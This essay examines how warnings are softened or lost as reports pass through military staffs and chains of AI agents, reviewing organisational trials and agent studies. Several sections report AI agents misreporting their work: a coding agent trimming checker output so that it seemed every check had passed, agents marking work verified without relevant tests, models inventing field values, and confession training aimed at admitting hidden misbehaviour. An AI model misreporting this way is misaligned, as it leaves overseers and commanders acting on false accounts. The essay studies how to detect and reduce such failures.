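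In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which offers commercial chatbots, at first Google's Gemini, to about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors for unclassified work. Its advertised uses included summarising long documents. A platoon commander could use it to rewrite a patrol's unclassified report.

*MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that intelligence officers in a US Marine unit used language models during a deployment in the Pacific to translate and summarise foreign news. One of them also used the models to help write daily and weekly reports for his commanders. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies use a tool called Osiris, which writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available material.

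Two projects move people further from the source information. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a system whose agents are meant to help the staffs of two regional commands draft plans and test them in simulations. Also in 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, announced that the agency would send commanders entirely machine-generated intelligence in a fixed template.

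| Use | Automated steps before a person reads the result | What happens to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on GenAI.mil | One | It stays with whoever uploaded it, unless they forward it |
| Osiris | At least one | Annotations let an analyst trace the summary |
| Marine unit's news reports | One or two (translation and summary) | The officer can return to the article, in a foreign language |
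| Maven Smart System | At least two (detection and combination with other data) | The operator can see boxes drawn on the imagery |
| Thunderforge | Not public | Not public |
| Fully machine-made intelligence products | At least two (detection and filling in the template) | Not public |

The counts are inferences from how the tools work, and they cover only the steps up to the first human reader. That reader is often a junior officer or an analyst, so the commander may be several steps further away. A US intelligence directive requires finished analytic products to cite the reports behind them, which makes their claims easier to trace. But an operations officer can copy a sentence from such a product onto a slide without its citations.

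An intelligence product that no analyst has worked on can't be softened by an analyst's fear of his boss, but there is also no analyst to complain if it is misleading. The inquiries at Central Command began because someone who knew the intelligence thought the published version was too optimistic.

### An illustration of one route through a staff

The following route is invented, but each tool in it does something that the systems above already do or that their makers have advertised. The patrol has again found the bridge's east pier washed out.

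| Who or what writes | Text that goes to the next step |
|---|---|
| Patrol leader | "East pier footing gone, two of four beams cracked. No vehicles. Passable on foot." (photographs attached) |
| Chatbot that the platoon commander uses | "Significant damage to east pier and beams. Vehicle crossing not recommended." |
| Platoon commander | "Significant damage to east pier and beams. Vehicle crossing not recommended pending inspection." |
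| Battalion tool that condenses forty reports | "Bridge: damage reported, inspection pending." |
| Operations officer | The same line, moved from "urgent" to "engineering tasks" |
| Planning agent at brigade | "Route viable. One engineering inspection pending." |

The chatbot weakened "no vehicles" to "not recommended", and the platoon commander pasted in only the text, without the photographs. He knew that the company wanted this route, so he added "pending inspection", a reasonable request. That gave the battalion tool a status to report instead of the warning, and it dropped the advice against vehicles. The operations officer saw a line about an inspection and filed it with the inspections. He might have stopped the convoy if he had read "no vehicles". The warning never reached the planning agent, so even an honest agent could have called the route viable.

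Here the human and machine changes reinforced each other. A person chose the softer phrase, and a program with no stake in the convoy kept it because it was short and looked like a conclusion.

Chatbots could also make it easier for people to soften reports. Suppose a model softens a warning in 10 percent of its drafts and exaggerates it in another 10 percent, so its errors are balanced. An officer who prefers the softer version asks for up to three drafts and uses the first soft one. He will find one in 27 percent of cases (1 − 0.9³), so his choices make the reports too optimistic overall. He may also be more comfortable sending a softened warning that he didn't write himself.

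The effect of AI on a reporting chain also depends heavily on whether it adds steps or removes them. In the invented route, two officers and three programs handle the patrol leader's report before it reaches the brigade commander. If each independently lost the warning 10 percent of the time, a made-up rate, it would get through in 59 percent of cases. With only the two officers it would get through in 81 percent, and with only the three programs in 73 percent. A single agent that read the patrol's own report and wrote directly for the commander would raise the figure to 90 percent.

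Deployed AI agents might lose more or fewer warnings than officers do. Audits of AI summaries found changes in both directions, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of a military staff's reports with and without AI tools.

### No public case of a military decision harmed this way

No public record appears to show that an AI summary softened a report and thereby harmed a military decision. The developers' disclosures are about coding, office work and simulated tasks, and the public descriptions of military tools cover their intended uses.

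The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the tools are recent and much of the relevant work is secret. To establish a case, an investigator would need the original report, every summary made from it, the text that the decision-maker read, and some reason to think that the original would have changed the decision. Even the large inquiry at Central Command could compare only first drafts with final versions. If a platoon commander pastes a report into a chatbot and copies out the answer, the file that reaches battalion may contain no sign that a model wrote it.

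## Trials of remedies in organisations and agent systems

Downs and Wilensky wanted leaders to look past the official chain of command. Between them they recommended fewer layers, overlapping sources and direct contact with people at the lowest level. They based their advice on theory and past failures rather than trials, but others have since tested measures close to each one. Developers of AI agents can use similar measures, such as removing a layer, keeping the original report or sending a second reader to the source.

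### Fewer layers, a second source and direct contact

Removing layers gives each superior more subordinates and less time for each one. In *Effects of Flat and Tall Organization Structure* (1969), Rocco Carzo and John Yanouzas had groups of 15 people run a simulated business. The tall groups had four levels, and the flat groups had one president supervising the other 14 people. Both kinds of group took about the same time to make decisions, but the tall groups made better profits, perhaps because more people reviewed each decision. The experiment didn't measure the accuracy of reports, so the claim that fewer layers produce more candid reports still rests mainly on arguments like Downs's.

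The evidence for a second source is stronger. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid its own environmental auditor, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common pool and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and these plants then polluted less. The trial changed the auditors' pay and the checking together, so the effect of the second measurement can't be separated out.

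Direct contact worked in one trial and backfired in another. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) studied payments to farmers in the Indian state of Telangana in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*. Officials in randomly chosen areas learned that callers would ask farmers directly whether the money had arrived. In those areas, the number of farmers who did not receive it fell by 7.8 percent.

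Tucker and Singer (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, randomly selected hospitals for an 18-month programme in which senior managers watched frontline work and asked staff about problems. Across 56 work areas, the programme on average made performance worse. Areas did better when a senior manager was responsible for getting the problems solved. A quarter of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept quiet because they thought speaking up would change nothing. A manager who collects complaints without acting on them gives staff another reason to think so.

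### Making bad news safe to report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a Virginia mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, but the warning went only to United's own pilots. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

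The scheme has collected well over a million reports, but that total doesn't measure how much safer the scheme made flying. It opened to the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group, and aircraft and training improved over the same years. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how often an event happens.

Counting reported errors can make a candid unit look worse than a secretive one, so punishing units for high counts can penalise honesty. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units and found higher recorded error rates where nurses rated their leaders better. Interviews suggested that nurses in those units were more willing to discuss mistakes.

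Coutifaris and Grant (2022), in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, tested whether leaders can create openness in their teams. They randomly assigned some leaders to tell their teams about criticism they had received and others to ask their teams for feedback. A year later, sharing criticism had made team members feel safer about speaking up, but asking for feedback had not. The trial measured how safe people felt, so it doesn't show whether more bad news reached the leaders.

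Another remedy is to appoint someone to argue against the plan. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested this in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members all preferred the same option tended to look for information that supported it. Appointing a devil's advocate reduced this tendency less than including a member who really preferred another option. A commander would therefore probably learn more from an officer who prefers another route than from one she has told to object to hers.

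### Fewer tiers of agents

Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, gives an argument for fewer layers in agent systems. In this model, an agent that receives *b* findings passes on each one with probability *Cb*^(−δ), so a longer list leaves each finding a smaller chance. A single agent that reads all *N* findings carries forward *CN*^(1−δ) of them. With *k* tiers that each condense *N*^(1/*k*) items at a time, the result is

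*Y* = *C*^*k* *N*^(1−δ).

Splitting the work shortens each agent's list, but the crowding penalty applies at every tier. These two effects cancel exactly, leaving an extra factor of *C* for each added tier.

Records of deployed research agents give estimates of 0.34 for δ and 0.57 for *C*. In separate records of multi-agent systems, about one in sixteen briefs from one agent to another went off target. Together, these figures imply that one agent with 100 findings would pass on about 12, two tiers about 6 and three tiers about 3.

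These numbers probably overstate the harm to important news. The estimate of *C* comes from searches that returned a single result, not from one agent summarising another's report. It measures how often the agent's next message mentioned that result, so a useless result that the agent sensibly ignored counts as lost, just as an omitted report of a washed-out pier would.

Tiers also have a benefit, because an error in a subagent's working text disappears with the subagent, while an error that reaches the top agent stays. With two tiers, the top agent reads 10 summaries instead of 100 findings, so it has fewer chances to absorb an error. In the model, two or three tiers best balance this benefit against the loss.

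### Keeping the original reports

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested whether less gets lost when the author of each summary can read the full record as well as the previous summary. The test used 56 small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents played one life each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. A note had room for all of a game's rules, since the designer had stated them within the same limit.

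The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores out of 5 for lives five to eight, on the ten games where passing notes lowered its scores the most.

| What the next agent received | What the author of the note could read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | One life and the record of every earlier life | 3.47 |
| A 1,500-character note | The previous note and one life | 3.83 |
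| The complete record | No note | 4.29 |
| Everything, because one agent played all eight lives | No note | 4.24 |

Access to the record recovered 70 percent of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol, 82 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 40 percent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, each on its own ten worst games. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered about 60 percent. Asking the agents to revise the note they inherited, or to list what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open, helped little.

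Liu attributes the loss to what the summaries' writers had not yet worked out. Suppose one patrol notices a scrape on the bridge's east pier, the next sees that the railing is out of line, and a third finds a dip in the road. None of these alone shows that the bridge is failing. If each patrol leader reads only the previous summary, which says "no serious defects", nobody can put the three observations together. Telling the patrols to be candid wouldn't help, because no one has softened anything.

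Keeping the record takes up storage, and whoever writes the next summary has to read more each time, though the next reader still gets only a short note. The games are synthetic and the notes contained no good or bad news as such, so the gain may be larger or smaller for real reports.

Originals also need labels showing their source. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one agent system in daily use, describes how true but unlabelled background material led a model to attribute information to the wrong source. Similarly, attaching a photograph of a sound bridge to the wrong patrol's report could lead a reader to attribute it to that patrol.

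### Instructions to preserve, and fields for what must not happen

In Zeng's relay of short briefs, a strong model told to convey every fact in prose lost none of them. Zeng reports that messages written under this instruction averaged 143 tokens, compared with 194 for the form with six fixed headings. The strong model also used about four times as many hidden reasoning tokens to fill in the form. But an agent that passes on every fact does not reduce what the next level has to read. A battalion with forty reports would send all forty to brigade, and the commander would have to do the selecting herself.

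A middle course is to let agents shorten everything except a few reserved items. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested four such items in office tasks where a rule forbade an action until someone gave approval. A reviewing agent had correctly found that the approval was missing, but in some versions the message to the next agent called it a formality. For the bridge, the four items could be:

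- Stop status: no vehicles may cross.
- Prerequisite: engineers must repair the pier and test the bridge.
- Authority: only the brigade engineer can reopen it.
- Fallback: use the northern road.

Sun and colleagues gave the same 64 damaged messages to agents that had to act on them, and changed either the message or the agents' instructions.

| Change | Agent recognised that the condition was binding | Agent chose the forbidden action |
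|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four items restored to the message | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the stop status restored | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Message unchanged, agent told to check for authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |

In the last row, the agent instructed to check for authorisation behaved safely, but the message remained as misleading as before, so another reader without that instruction could still send the convoy.

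Two features of the experiment limit what its results show. The agents' instructions told them to stop for an explicit blocker and to proceed despite caveats, so the stop status mattered partly by design. The researchers also inserted the correct items from the original record, whereas an agent that has misunderstood the patrol's report, or would rather not pass it on, might fill in the same fields wrongly.

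### A form with a place for failure

The relay experiment and the experiment with broken tools seem to support opposite conclusions about using forms. Fixed headings helped a weak model keep facts over repeated handovers, but agents reported failures much less often when they had to answer in a fixed format. The likely explanation is that a form helps agents keep the information it has a place for and leads them to drop the rest. Every fact in Zeng's briefs fit under a heading, while many of the answer formats Guo and colleagues imposed had no place for a statement such as "I could not open the file".

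If this is right, a form should keep its fixed headings and add one for failures and doubts. An agent could then write "load calculations: file would not open" without breaking the format. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues similarly that a field can hide whether its author was sure of the value. A form with a field for the bridge's permitted load would therefore need another for how the agent arrived at the figure.

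*PhantomFill* (2026) tested part of this idea. It asked models to fill in fields for which the input gave no answer, and compared free text, a compulsory form and a form with an escape value in every field. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus chose the escape value nearly every time. But in 203 trials where software forced the output to fit the form, models never chose it for the three fields where any other value would be invented. They did use it on a fourth field, where it didn't affect whether they had invented anything. Giving models a place to report failure therefore isn't enough for every model.

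Two question-answering experiments suggest that agents might overuse such a field. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a line in the instructions that told open models how to decline to answer raised the average share of declined questions from 20 to 91 percent. Raising the confidence the instructions required for an answer from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed how often the models declined, because they were responding to the option rather than comparing their confidence with the threshold. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) likewise found that models answered "Unknown" much more often when it was added to the possible answers. If agents wrote "could not confirm" about most bridges, their commander would soon ignore the field.

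None of these experiments tested the whole proposal. A full test would need a chain of agents, some of whose tools fail. One group of agents would report in free prose, another on a form without a failure field and a third on a form with one. Half of the tasks would succeed, so that the test would also catch false reports of failure. After each handover, a program would check whether the failure was still in the message. The test would be worth running with both a weak and a strong model, because Zeng's form made a difference only for the weak one.

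A developer could also have ordinary software fill in the failure field. If a tool returns an error, the program running the agent can copy it into the report, so the model cannot leave it out. This works only if the program records errors correctly. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a system in which a weekly review job marked its status as successful use of a language model even when the model had failed and a backup routine had filled the review with leftover headings.

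### Admitting shortcomings in a separate report

Confession training tries to remove a model's incentive to hide what it did. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, by Joglekar and colleagues (2025). The model gives its main answer, then writes a separate confession. Training rewards the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the main answer scored. The trained models rarely failed to confess misbehaviour.

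Suppose a grader gives 0.9 to an answer that looks complete and 0.3 to one that admits a shortcut. With a single grade, an agent scores 0.6 more by hiding the shortcut. If the answer keeps its 0.9 whatever a separate confession contains, and an honest confession earns another 1, the agent scores 1.9 in total by admitting the shortcut. Pilots who report to NASA are in a similar position, because their reports generally don't count against them.

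The incentive to be honest still depends on the grader. If a grader catches a false denial with probability *q* and otherwise believes it, the denial scores 1 − *q* on average, only *q* less than an honest admission. The advantage of honesty is therefore close to zero for a shortcut that graders almost never notice. Graders who believe every admission would also reward false ones, so a test of confessions should count both false denials and false admissions.

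Li and colleagues extended the method by training models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, which also made them more willing to admit hidden objectives that the researchers had given them. The original method and this extension both change the weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so they could make that work worse. *Split Personality Training* instead puts the honest reporter into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model does its main task. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also trains an adapter for each model, so that the model describes behaviour it learned in fine-tuning. That would help a developer inspect a model before release, but it doesn't test whether an agent admits that it skipped a file.

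A confession also has to reach someone who can act on it. If the road subagent admits that it never opened the load calculations, but the orchestrator passes on only the main answer, the commander won't find out. Someone has to decide whether the confession goes to her, to a separate inspector or into a log, which may go unread.

### Checks by a second agent

A second agent can check a report against the source. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system in which one agent drafts a document, a second compares it with the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing them. Software enforces who can read what. Over 474 small writing tasks, the second agent judged 52 percent of the drafts it reviewed to be fabricated. Completed tasks took 4.3 rounds of revision on average and cost 29 cents each, but the system never completed 31 percent of the tasks.

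In one case the system was given an impossible task, and over five rounds it went from inventing content to refusing and proposing alternatives. This is encouraging, because the checker gave the author agent a reason to report failure. But the study did not compare the system with a single agent, and the 52 percent figure is the checker's own judgement. All the agents came from one model family, and the system drafted the paper under its human author's direction.

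Checking a report is harder when its source is a log of actions. An agent that says "all checks passed" may have run a real command whose result doesn't support the claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that cut a code checker's output down to a line stating that it had checked 236 files in 144 milliseconds, which doesn't show whether the files had errors. The paper recommends that agents attach evidence to each claim and list the checks still to do. Its tool for detecting false claims missed some and flagged some true ones, so the paper recommends it as an aid to human reviewers.

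A verification field can also be wrong. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examined whether coding agents that marked their work as verified had run a relevant test after their last change. In the first phase, the paper's method reduced unsupported marks from 13 to 5 in 510 runs. Over complete runs, including work that agents resumed later, unsupported marks rose from 22 to 32, an increase that chance could explain. The reviewer was another AI agent, which could see the overall results.

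Logs are a better check on a report than its author's own account of the work. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, the log showed which files an agent had skipped even when its report did not mention them. A log can show that an agent never opened the patrol's spreadsheet, but only a reader who understands bridges can judge whether "structural concerns" is a fair summary of it.

### Why copies of one model may add little

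If an agent softens 20 warnings and a checker with access to the originals catches 80 percent of them, four get through. Now suppose the checker is a copy of the same model, and the model softened 15 of the 20 because it rates a washed-out footing as minor. The copy will probably make the same mistake about those 15. If it does, and catches 80 percent of the other five, 16 get through instead of four.

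Using another company's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong answers, they would agree by chance a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but the more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

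A copy can still be useful as a checker if its task differs from the author's. The author decides what matters in a long report, whereas a checker can go through it line by line and check whether each prohibition appears in the summary. A model that would leave the pier out of a summary may well notice that it is missing when asked to look for it. This may be why Waites's checker rejected so many drafts by agents from its own family, although the study didn't measure how many errors the checker missed.

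Parallel chains that run on one model have the same weakness. None of these agent experiments compared one reporting chain with two. Two chains also roughly double the processing, and the commander gets more false alarms if she acts on a warning from either chain. A version that needs less processing would give two agents different sources, for example by having one read the patrol's photographs while the other reads the text.
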